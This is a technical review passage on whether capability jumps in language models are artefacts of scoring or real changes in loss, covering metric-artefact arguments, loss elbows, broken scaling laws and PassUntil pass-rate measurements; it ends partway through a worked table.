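# Capability jumps that remain under continuous metrics or appear in the loss itself

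## Why sudden abilities were called an artefact of scoring

A capability jump occurs when a language model's performance changes much faster than its earlier trend as the model gets larger or trains for longer. Researchers have reported such jumps in arithmetic, word puzzles, exam questions and many other tasks since OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020. Since 2023 they have also debated how many of the jumps happen in the models and how many come from the way people score them. The answer matters for forecasting because developers can measure a smoothly growing ability in small models and extrapolate, but a jump may give the next model an ability, possibly a dangerous one, that smaller models showed no sign of.

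### Loss, scaling laws and emergence

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a digit. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that came next in the text gets more probability. This lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, averaged over examples. With natural logarithms, a model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token. The loss falls to 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and to zero at a probability of 1. The pretraining loss is the average loss over the general text on which developers train the model.

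Pretraining loss falls smoothly as models get bigger. A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that relates loss to model size, data or compute. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by the same fraction. Researchers have fitted such curves across more than seven orders of magnitude.

Scores on particular tasks often did not follow that pattern. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples and gave the phenomenon its most common definition, which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot of score against training compute, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above it. They argued that no one could have predicted the rise from the flat part of the plot. On a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit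 numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture was the reason. Google's PaLM, which had a similar architecture and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance, so greater scale was enough.

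The definition combines sharpness and unpredictability, but one can occur without the other. For example, a formula written in advance can predict a very steep curve.

### From smooth loss to a sudden score

Wei and colleagues had already raised the concern that exact match, which gives a point only if the whole answer is right, could make gradual improvement in a long answer look sudden. They also found that the loss on six tasks improved among small models whose scores were still at chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

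Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this worry into a model that makes predictions. Their metric-artefact argument is that abilities appear suddenly because a nonlinear or all-or-nothing metric is used to score outputs that improve smoothly.

It starts by supposing that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

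loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative.

Since loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the probability of getting one token right is

p(N) = exp(−loss(N)),

which creeps up towards 1 as N grows. Now let the answer be L tokens long and give credit only if all L are correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L.

Independence is false for real models, as Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote, and their appendix reaches the same formula through what they call "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry". They need only the rough shape. For an answer of five tokens it looks like this:

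| Probability that one token is right | Loss per token | Probability that all five are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

From the first row to the second, the per-token probability grows by a factor of 1.6 and the exact-match score by a factor of ten. The last column is computed from the same probabilities and shows no sharp jump.

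Suppose α = −0.5, chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy, and consider four models, each ten times the size of the one before. If the second has p = 0.50, the four values of p are 0.11, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.93, and the exact-match scores are 0.00002, 0.03, 0.33 and 0.71. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next about three, so a reader of the plot would conclude that the ability appeared with the third model. The secondary part of the argument is that a test of n questions cannot register success rates much below 1/n, so small models look wholly incapable when they are only very bad. Testing too few large models adds to the appearance of a sudden jump.

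Multiple-choice questions have no long answer in which errors can compound, but their scoring can still produce a jump. The usual score is 1 if the model puts the most probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. Suppose three models give the correct option on a two-option question probabilities of 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51. Their scores are 0, 0 and 1. Their Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (lower is better), are 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24 if one counts only the correct option. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives the analogy of an athlete whose jump height grows steadily with practice, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises from almost nothing to near certainty within a short period.

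The formula can be tested on a real jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) repeats well-known figures for three-digit addition: 1% accuracy at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If loss per token is a power law in parameter count, then so is the negative logarithm of accuracy, with the same exponent, whatever the length of the answer. Fitting the first two figures gives an exponent of about −0.78, which predicts an accuracy of about 72% at 175 billion parameters. The fit uses only two rounded percentages, and rounding alone could move the result by ten points or so. Still, the jump from 8% to 80% is about what a smoothly falling loss would produce.

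### The three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four models from the publicly available GPT-3 family (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters) on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Scored by exact match, answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer. By their formula, this distance should be about L(1 − p) for an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, and the improvement with model size looked smooth, as expected. They also generated more test questions and kept exact match. Every model now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as expected from the formula p^L for exact-match accuracy. This second result is stronger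 evidence because it keeps the contested metric and explains its behaviour.

Berti and colleagues doubt that sudden abilities are an artefact of scoring. They object that edit distance may reward answers that merely look right. The correct sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is one token away but wrong by 7,000. They also object that the plots with extra test questions have a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. The first objection is fair if the aim is to measure arithmetic skill, but it does not show that the skill itself jumps. The second is only partly relevant, because the claim was that the steep rise in accuracy, which nobody denies, follows from a gradual change per token. The critics are right that the match between formula and data is judged by eye, with no error bounds. There are also only four models,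 with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the plot could miss substantial changes within that 26-fold gap.

The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 language model tasks. If jumps were properties of the tasks and models, they should appear under all reasonable metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues computed an "emergence score" for each combination of task, metric and model family. This score is the difference between the best and worst results, divided by the typical change in result from one model size to the next. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench prefers, at most five showed possible emergence. In a separate list of emergent cases that Wei had marked by hand, two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for over 92%.

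That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. It describes which metrics the claimed jumps were found under, and a metric can be common among jumps because it is common among the tasks that jump. Showing that the metric causes the jump requires scoring the same task with a different metric. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA, whose outputs were public, and the jumps under multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score. Berti and colleagues count three tasks in this test, one of which had not looked emergent under multiple-choice grade either. Whether Brier scores smooth out jumps on other exams is disputed. Berti and colleagues also find the survey's cut-off, an emergence score of 100, too strict. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% across four models, which most people would call a jump, give an emergence score of only 8.5.

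The survey raised a separate statistical problem. More than 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families make some 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure of about a million is apparently a mistake). With that many curves, a few will jump by chance.

In the third test, the researchers tried to produce jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly with network size. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, an "ability" to reconstruct images appeared suddenly for some cut-offs. Networks that classify handwritten digits and characters behaved the same way when they had to get several images in a row right to score a point. The choice of metric alone can therefore make smooth progress look like a jump. Only the first two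 tests address whether a metric produced any particular jump in a language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues qualified their argument in places. They write that nobody should read the paper as claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities, and that their message is that the cases reported earlier "might likely be a mirage induced by researcher analyses". Elsewhere the preprint makes the stronger claim that the choice of metric is "likely wholly responsible" for emergence. In the conference version, they softened a central caption from saying that the researcher's metrics create emergent abilities to saying that metrics can explain the observations without any fundamental change in the models.

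### What the argument takes for granted

One reply to the argument is that the harsh metric is often the right one. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. Windows on Theory adds that much real work, especially reasoning, consists of many steps that must all succeed, and that people often cannot split a task into its steps before they have solved it. A smooth curve for each step then doesn't help forecast success on the whole task. These are good reasons to keep caring about exact match, but they still explain the sharpness by the scoring, so they leave open whether anything underneath changes sharply too.

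Wei also replied that smoothness under some metrics on some tasks does not prove smoothness on all tasks. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, similarly said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the literature still contains discontinuities, even for one-step predictions and continuous metrics.

A continuous metric is a score that changes only slightly when the model's output probabilities change slightly. It prevents the scoring from turning a small change in those probabilities into a jump, but the probabilities themselves can still change sharply from one model to the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines a measured ability by a sequence of models, a distribution of questions and a scoring function. Making the scoring function continuous does not restrict how the models in the sequence differ.

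Suppose that, in the five-token example, p is 0.10 for the first three of four increasingly large models and 0.90 for the fourth. Between the third model and the fourth, the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 4.5 to 0.5, and the loss per token falls from 2.30 to 0.11. Exact match jumps too, but it didn't create the jump. The mathematics of metrics doesn't rule out such a family of models. Schaeffer and colleagues rule it out by assuming, in the first line of their derivation, that loss falls smoothly with size.

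Schaeffer and colleagues assume only that loss improves smoothly and predictably, not that it must follow a power law, and they support this assumption with scaling laws. But those laws mostly describe loss averaged over large bodies of text, while the derivation depends on the loss on the tokens of one task. Sums of four-digit numbers make up a tiny share of training text, so the loss on them could fall suddenly with little effect on the average. Schaeffer and colleagues also mention a rival account, by Caballero and others, in which the power law itself changes at certain points. On that view, some emergent abilities are real and would remain under a smoother metric.

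So whether the loss on a given task is smooth has to be tested case by case, and the evidence so far is mixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a paper on forecasting from small models, cites a count in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, and says that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, likewise concludes that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not others.

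The function p^5 is continuous in p, so an exact-match rate measured finely enough is also a continuous metric in the strict sense, although it is steep in places. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses a score with a stricter guarantee. The score is the largest loss on any single token of the answer, so it can never change by more than the per-token losses do, but it can still jump if they jump. When a jump remains under a new metric, one should therefore check how steeply the new score responds to the model's probabilities, and whether a smooth p could still explain the curve.

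### Shapes of sharpness, and the axis along which they appear

People use "jump" for several quite different shapes, and they call for different evidence.

A kink is a point where the slope of a curve changes abruptly but the curve itself does not jump. For example, loss on a task might fall slowly up to some model size and quickly beyond it. A kink is enough to make an extrapolation badly wrong, but when there are few data points and some noise, it is easy to see a kink that isn't there.

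In acceleration, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct grows faster and faster with model size, beyond what the standard scaling formula allows, but no point on the curve is special. Showing this requires a formula to compare with and a way to measure very small success rates, since those in the early part of the curve are far too low for an ordinary test to detect.

When researchers train the same model many times and change only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data, some runs learn the task and others fail, with few in between. A scaling curve with one run per size can then jump because the run at one size failed and the run at the next succeeded, even when the share of successful runs rises gradually.

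The remaining shape is a plateau followed by a drop, where the loss of a single model hardly changes for a long time during training and then falls suddenly. The sharp change is in the loss itself, which the metric-artefact argument takes to be smooth, although that argument was about model size rather than training time.

That difference matters because researchers use three different horizontal axes. When the axis is model scale, each point is a different model, usually at the end of its training. Developers typically multiply the size from one model to the next (PaLM came in 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), so the axis is normally logarithmic, and sceptics have asked whether the logarithmic scale produces the jumps. Wei redrew the GPT-3 arithmetic curve on a linear axis, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. When the axis is pretraining loss, models of different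 sizes and stages of training share one plot, ordered by how well they predict general text. When the axis is training time, the plot shows a single model step by step.

A jump along one of these axes may not appear along another. Wei and colleagues plotted exam scores for two model families against both compute and a measure of loss on Wikipedia text. The curves looked alike, but only because compute and loss happened to move together in those families. Late in training the loss falls very slowly, so a score that rises sharply over a tenth of a unit of loss may take a large part of the run to do so and look gradual against training steps. And if every model in a family goes through the same sudden drop early in training, a plot of the finished models will show no jump.

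## Cross-entropy curves that bend on BIG-Bench tasks

The argument that capability jumps are artefacts of the metric assumes that loss falls smoothly with model size. A year before Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument, Wei and colleagues had plotted the loss on six tasks where scores jump. The loss was already improving among small models, and on some tasks it began to fall faster at about the size where scores started to rise sharply.

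### Six tasks rescored by loss

All six tasks come from BIG-Bench, and Wei and colleagues chose them because LaMDA models seemed to learn them suddenly. Three require a written answer: modified arithmetic (three-digit addition and subtraction, and two-digit multiplication), transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), and unscrambling the letters of a word. The usual score is exact match for arithmetic and unscrambling, and BLEU for the IPA task. BLEU measures how many short runs of words an answer shares with a reference answer. The other three are multiple choice. Scores on all six stayed near chance in models trained with up to about 10^22 operations, or up to 27 billion parameters.

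Wei and colleagues distinguished two possible outcomes where the score is flat across the small models. If the loss is also flat, these models do not get better at the task with size. If the loss falls, they are improving in a way the score cannot reflect, and at some critical size the improvement lifts the score above chance. The loss fell on all six tasks.

So far this is what the metric-artefact argument predicts. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also has what Wei and colleagues call an "elbow" at the point where the error rate drops. A single power law can't produce an elbow where improvement speeds up. Plotted against the logarithm of model size or compute, a power-law loss falls most steeply at the start and then levels off, even with a constant added for the loss that no model can avoid.

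The loss curves bend more sharply on some tasks than on others. In his 2023 reply to critics, Wei describes the loss on modified arithmetic as only slightly smoother than the error rate, while the loss on the IPA task has a large kink that breaks the trend and is hard to predict. Wei asks whether one could predict a sudden ability by extrapolating the loss from small models and then converting the predicted loss into a score. This might work where the loss follows a steady trend. If the curve bends somewhere beyond the largest model tested, the predicted loss will be wrong even before it is converted into a score.

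### When right and wrong answers separate

On the multiple-choice tasks, a falling loss is harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues plotted the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options separately and found that the loss fell for both, even though the options' probabilities add up to 1. They attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities, so the average contains fewer very large penalties.

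Suppose a small model picks one of two options at random on every question and gives it a probability of 0.99. The correct option gets 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half, so the average loss is 2.31. A larger model that gives both options 0.50 has a loss of 0.69. Both models perform at chance, so the loss is 70% lower only because the larger model is less overconfident.

A falling loss on these tasks therefore doesn't show that the small models were gaining the ability. The gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers is better evidence, since on average it is zero for both models in the example. Wei and colleagues found that on all three tasks this gap opens at a certain scale, and that accuracy rises substantially as it does. The gap is a continuous function of the model's probabilities, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create it. Wei and colleagues don't quantify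 how abruptly the gap opens.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's multiple-choice jumps disappear under the Brier score. But in the example of the two imaginary models, the Brier score for the correct option improves from 0.49 to 0.25 with no gain in ability. A Brier curve can therefore fall steadily across the sizes at which models begin to tell right answers from wrong ones, and make it hard to see where that ability begins.

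### Partial credit

If exact match creates the jumps, scores that reward partly correct answers should remove them. Wei and colleagues took three emergent BIG-Bench tasks with written answers and plotted every metric that BIG-Bench supplies for them. These included BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with reference answers, and BLEURT, a neural network trained to imitate human ratings. They left out word unscrambling and a task about copying words in a given pattern, because only exact match makes sense for those tasks. The jump appeared under every metric on all three tasks.

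A metric that gives partial credit can still rise much faster than per-word accuracy, though. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference. If each word is right with probability p, independently of the others, those shares are roughly p, p², p³ and p⁴, and the score is about p^2.5. When p rises fourfold, from 0.2 to 0.8, BLEU rises 32-fold, from about 0.018 to 0.57.

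Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar objection to ROUGE-L-Sum. This metric is based on the longest series of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, and it can combine matches with different references. In their example, a five-word answer shares two words with one reference and three with another, and it gets credit for four because one word is in both matches. Combining matches favours models that make few mistakes, and in simulations the score fell sharply when the error rate per token went from 5% to 10%. But combining matches requires more than one reference answer, so the objection has little force for a task with a single right answer, such as a sum.

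In their survey, Berti and colleagues list arithmetic, periodic elements, French–English translation and the IPA task as cases that jump even with partial credit, but the evidence for some of these cases is weak. They also report that jumps on modified arithmetic and periodic elements disappeared when the creators of BIG-Bench used smoother metrics, and Wei and colleagues classify periodic elements as a task that improves smoothly. For French–English translation, the survey cites a jump in BLEU, which is steep for the reason just given.

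Srivastava and colleagues (2022), who introduced BIG-Bench, had also looked at the loss. As Wei reports their result, the log-probability of the correct answer improves smoothly with model size even where the score jumps. Wei and colleagues used the same set-up and say they confirm this. Both papers report that loss falls before the score improves, but "smooth" and "elbow" are different descriptions of how it falls. Wei and colleagues neither fitted a curve to the loss nor tested for a bend, so the choice between the two words depends on how one reads the plots.

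### How strong the evidence for a bend is

Ten of the 13 LaMDA models have fewer than 9 billion parameters, and the other three have 29, 69 and 137 billion (the 29-billion model is presumably the one listed as 27 billion in the text). The rise on each task therefore depends on two or three models, each trained once, so a single lucky run at 69 billion parameters could bend the curve.

The bend in the loss curve also doesn't independently confirm the jump in the score. Wei and colleagues selected tasks whose scores jumped, then measured the same models' loss on those tasks. If one training run happened to turn out well on a task, both the score and the loss would improve.

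Some of the test sets are also tiny. The multiple-choice task on logical arguments has 32 questions, so an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The loss is also noisy with so few questions, since one question on which the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.001 adds 0.22 to the average.

The LaMDA models also differ in how much data they were trained on, which complicates the comparison. The models with 8.6 and 29 billion parameters each trained on 132 billion tokens, but the 69-billion model trained on 292 billion tokens and the 137-billion model on 674 billion. Below 29 billion parameters, the models grew while the amount of data mostly fell or stayed level. Above it, parameters and data both roughly doubled at each step. Loss depends on both, so it should fall somewhat faster from that point even if the task had no threshold. Part of the bend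 may therefore come from how Google trained this series, though this doesn't explain why the IPA curve bends so much more than the arithmetic curve, and it wouldn't make the jump an artefact of scoring.

In a more controlled experiment, summarised by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into a large body of web text and found that how much biographical knowledge a model acquired changed abruptly at a certain model size. The change also appeared in the validation loss, the cross-entropy on text held out from training. So the loss curve on a narrow body of text can bend with scale, at least when the task is to memorise facts.

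Wei accepts part of the complaint that too few model sizes were tested. Nobody expects a model with 1,000,000 parameters to perform at chance and one with 1,000,001 to score 90%, and the curve might well look smooth with enough sizes in between. But he argues that performance would still be flat below some threshold and rise above it, and that extrapolating from the flat part would not predict the rise.

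### Fitting a bend and predicting one

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula for curves that bend, the smoothly broken power law. With one bend it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f),

where x is the quantity that grows, such as model size or training data, and y is the loss or another measure of performance. The constant a is the level that y approaches as x grows without limit, b sets the height of the curve, and d is the place where it bends. Each further bend multiplies the power-law term by another bracket with its own c, d and f.

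When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1, which leaves a power law with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(1/f), and raising it to the power −c₁·f gives (x/d)^(−c₁), so the curve is again a power law, now with exponent c₀ + c₁. The constant f controls how abrupt the change is. At f = 0.1, nearly all of it happens within a factor of two on either side of d, while at f = 1 it stretches over roughly a factor of ten on either side. A large kink like the one Wei sees on the IPA task would mean a large c₁ and a small f. For any positive f, even a very abrupt bend is mathematically smooth.

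Fitting this formula to a finished curve proves little because, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, it can fit any smooth curve if given enough segments. Even with a single bend it has six constants, and the LaMDA series has at most three models beyond its bend. Caballero and colleagues therefore fit the formula to points with smaller values of x and test how well it predicts held-out points with larger values. On 20 language tasks in which the amount of training data varied, it gave the most accurate extrapolation for 75%, compared with 10% for the next best formulas. However, the points used for fitting in these tests generally included the region around a bend.

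Their experiment on four-digit addition lacked that help. They trained a very small network on only these sums, with training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples, and averaged the results over more than 1,000 random seeds at each size. The curve bends at about 415 examples. They could extrapolate it accurately only when the fit included results from training sets of at least 720 examples, well past the bend. When they replaced the data with a noiseless simulation of the fitted curve, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, they still needed points up to 415 examples.

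The formula shows why. For a sharp bend with f = 0.1 and c₁ = 0.5, the bracket lowers the loss by about 0.005% at half the size where the bend occurs. To notice a bend only one doubling away, a researcher would have to measure the loss to within one part in 20,000, and the noise between runs would normally be larger than that. Bends are especially hard to detect along model size, where Caballero and colleagues found more variation between seeds than when they varied the training data. Seven GPT-3 sizes were enough to predict the eighth on some tasks, but many others would need considerably more.

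The name "broken power law" also covers formulas that cannot bend in this direction. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits loss against compute C with a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f). If the coefficients are positive, this curve can only flatten on a log-log plot, because the faster-falling term dominates first and the slower one later. A good fit with this formula is therefore not evidence that improvement in an ability speeds up. With any formula, a single best-fitting curve also doesn't show how uncertain its extrapolation is, a limitation that *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) raises about broken scaling laws too.

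Some bends may be predictable from trends that averaging over questions hides. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, separated easy questions from hard ones. As scale increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and then improved steadily. The opposing trends cancelled out at first, which kept the overall score flat. The score rose sharply once performance on easy questions began to improve again. Wu and Lo use the separate trends in models below this threshold to predict where it lies.

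### Twelve benchmarks across thousands of models

Another remedy for having too few models is to use thousands of them. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two sets of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. One set covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including the exam collection MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K. The other covered 4,569 models on six harder benchmarks. Performance changed gradually with model size, sometimes in waves, and none of the twelve benchmarks showed the standard pattern of a flat line followed by a sharp rise. Gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. Scores declined on three of the harder benchmarks. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (2024), which applies the same statistical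 methods to a large set of evaluation results, also reports findings that conflict with earlier assumptions about emergent abilities.

This is good evidence against a single size at which all models acquire the abilities these benchmarks measure, but much weaker evidence against jumps within one family of models. Sun and Wang used generalised additive mixed models, which draw smooth curves through the data, so a continuous curve is partly built into the method. Pooling many kinds of model smooths the curve further. If ten families each jump from 25% to 75%, but at ten different sizes, their average climbs in ten steps of five points and looks gradual. The benchmarks also average over many questions or whole tasks, and the analysis uses benchmark scores rather than the loss on the correct answers. A direct test of the IPA kink would need a single family with many closely spaced sizes, several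 runs at each size, and training data that grows in fixed proportion to the parameters.

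## Pass rates measured by sampling up to 100,000 answers

The bends in LaMDA's loss curves are hard to interpret partly because the amount of training data did not grow in proportion to model size. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, avoided this problem by training their own models, each on 20 tokens of text per parameter. They measured the pass rate, the probability that one sampled answer to a task is correct, instead of loss. The pass rate grew as a standard scaling law predicts on some tasks, but on others it grew faster and faster with model size, which they call accelerated emergence.

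### Sampling until an answer passes

A language model can pick each token at random according to its probabilities, so it may answer the same question differently each time. PassUntil, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, makes use of this. The model generates one answer after another to the same question, and a program checks each of them. Sampling stops once r answers have passed. If that took K answers, the estimated pass rate is

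PU = r/K.

They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after 100,000 answers on most tasks, or 10,000 on programming problems.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made very low success rates measurable by adding test questions, while PassUntil samples more answers to the same questions. A question with a pass rate of 10^-5 yields one success per 100,000 answers on average, but there is a 37% chance that a sample of that size contains none. In a trial with four small public models, most questions in two difficult tasks had at least one passing answer among 10,000 samples.

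Many different programs can solve the same programming problem, and a model can often produce the same string from several sequences of tokens. The pass rate covers all of these possibilities, so it can't be computed from only the probability the model gives to a reference answer, though that may seem simpler.

The method needs tasks on which guessing scores zero. On a question with four options, a random guess passes 25% of the time, and the noise around that figure would hide an improvement of one in 100,000. Some questions with written answers can also be guessed. The Emoji Movie task asks for the film that a row of emojis describes. Hu and colleagues removed nine of its 50 questions because the titles were common words, such as "It". Small and large models had similar pass rates on the removed questions.

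The estimate for a single question is coarse. With r = 1, a success on the Kth answer is compatible with any true rate between about 0.025/K and 3.7/K. The estimate is also too high on average, even though it is the maximum-likelihood estimate. If the true rate is 0.001, the average estimate is about 0.007 with r = 1 (1/K) and about 0.002 with r = 2 (2/K). For rates between 10^-5 and 0.1, this bias makes the straight scaling line described below 10–20% steeper but hardly bends it.

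### The straight line

To say that a pass rate speeds up, one needs a reference curve. Hu and colleagues derive theirs in much the same way as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, but let the loss differ from token to token. If the loss on token i of the correct answer is cᵢN^(−a), where N is the number of parameters, multiplying the token probabilities gives

PU = exp(−cN^(−a)), where c is the sum of the cᵢ.

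Taking the logarithm twice turns this curve into a straight line:

F = log(−log PU) = log c − a·log N.

F falls as the pass rate rises, and a steeper line means faster improvement. OpenAI had used a similar formula in its GPT-4 report to predict performance on programming problems.

Answer length affects only c. An answer ten times as long, with equally difficult tokens, has ten times the c, which raises F by log 10, or 2.3, at every model size and leaves the slope unchanged. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) reaches the same result for models that choose only among their most likely tokens. For these models, the negative logarithm of the success rate is the answer's length times a power law in model size.

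So exact-match scoring of long answers, one of the main suspected causes in the metric-artefact argument, can make the pass rate rise sharply but cannot make F curve. For example, GPT-3's pass rate on three-digit addition jumps, but the same results plotted as F form nearly a straight line.

The derivation assumes that one correct sequence of tokens is much more likely than the others, that the loss on each token can fall to zero, and that the losses on all tokens fall with the same exponent. If the loss has a floor above zero, or if the exponents differ, F bends towards slower growth. If F bends towards faster growth, the loss on the answer is falling faster than a power law allows, as it does at the elbows in the LaMDA curves. This contradicts the power law, but not the weaker assumption that loss improves smoothly with size.

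### Tasks that follow the line

Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They trained one series only on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. All the models had similar proportions, and their final training losses followed the usual scaling law. The researchers fitted the straight line to the six smaller models in each series and used it to predict the pass rate of the largest.

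They did this for HumanEval (164 programming problems with automatic tests), Emoji Movie, and Date Understanding (calculations with dates). They made two predictions for each task. The first used the average pass rate on the task. For the second, they fitted a line to each question and averaged the results. When a question had too few successes for a fit, they predicted the loss on its reference answer and converted that into a pass rate.

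| Task (training data) | Actual pass rate at 2.4 billion | Predicted from the average | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval (mixture) | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding (mixture) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (mixture) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The abstract highlights the first row, where the question-by-question prediction is off by only 0.05%. Such a small error is partly luck, since the same method is off by 2.9%, 1.7% and 19% in the other rows. On Emoji Movie, it is less accurate than the prediction from the average. The extrapolation is also short, because the largest model has only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest.

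The Emoji Movie result is still informative because researchers often cite this task as an example of sudden emergence. All seven models would probably have scored zero or close to it on a normal 41-question test, yet their pass rates were rising steadily. However, even the largest model passes only about one time in 400, so the experiment doesn't cover the sizes at which the ordinary score rises sharply, and F could bend there.

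### Tasks that speed up

The candidates for accelerated emergence come from eight BIG-Bench tasks called unnatural in-context learning. The model sees four worked examples of an odd rule and has to apply it to a new case. In one task, 2015-10-22 becomes !10!22!2015!. In others, the model has to copy or reverse a list of letters. In another, the minus sign means addition, so 10 − 10 = 20. The rules are unlikely to appear in the training text, so the model has to work them out from the examples.

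On five of the eight tasks, F is concave in log N, meaning that it falls increasingly steeply as the models grow. Hu and colleagues define accelerated emergence by this shape. On the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models never produced a correct answer in up to 100,000 attempts per question, leaving too few points to judge the shape. On one of these three, the curve bends slightly towards slower growth.

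The count of five is a little generous because it includes the task with the redefined minus sign, on which the researchers also report inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. A curve can be concave because performance falls and then recovers, rather than accelerating steadily as it does on the date task.

### Why several steps slow growth and several circuits speed it up

A popular explanation for sudden abilities is that a task has many steps, all of which must succeed. Hu and colleagues prove that this bends F the wrong way. Take a task with two steps, and let step i succeed with probability exp(−cᵢN^(−aᵢ)), independently of the other. The probabilities multiply, so

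−log PU = c₁N^(−a₁) + c₂N^(−a₂).

The rate at which F falls is an average of a₁ and a₂, weighted by each term's share of the sum. As N grows, the term with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so its share falls. The average therefore moves towards the smaller exponent, and F falls less steeply. If the exponents are equal, the rate stays constant. The same argument works for any number of steps. The easy gains come first, and F eventually falls at about the rate of the step that improves most slowly.

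Pass rates on tasks with many steps can still rise very sharply on an ordinary plot. The theorem assumes that each step follows the scaling law, so it doesn't rule out a task that accelerates because one of its steps does.

The researchers propose instead that a model contains several circuits, parts of the network that carry out particular computations, any of which may solve the task. Suppose each circuit's success rate follows the scaling law and the model does as well as its best circuit. Each circuit then has a straight line, and the model's F is the lowest of these lines at every size. The line that falls most steeply may start high, but it eventually drops below the others. F gets steeper each time a different line becomes the lowest, so it is concave.

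For example, suppose circuit A follows −log P = 8N^(−0.1) and circuit B follows −log P = 40N^(−0.5), where N is model size relative to the smallest model. Circuit A could be a crude shortcut that improves slowly, and circuit B could be a proper method that small models execute very badly.

| Model size | Pass rate of A | Pass rate of B | F if the better circuit decides | F if both must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
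| 1 | 0.00034 | 4 × 10^-18 | 2.08 | 3.87 |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.000003 | 1.85 | 2.94 |
| 100 | 0.0064 | 0.018 | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 1.66 |

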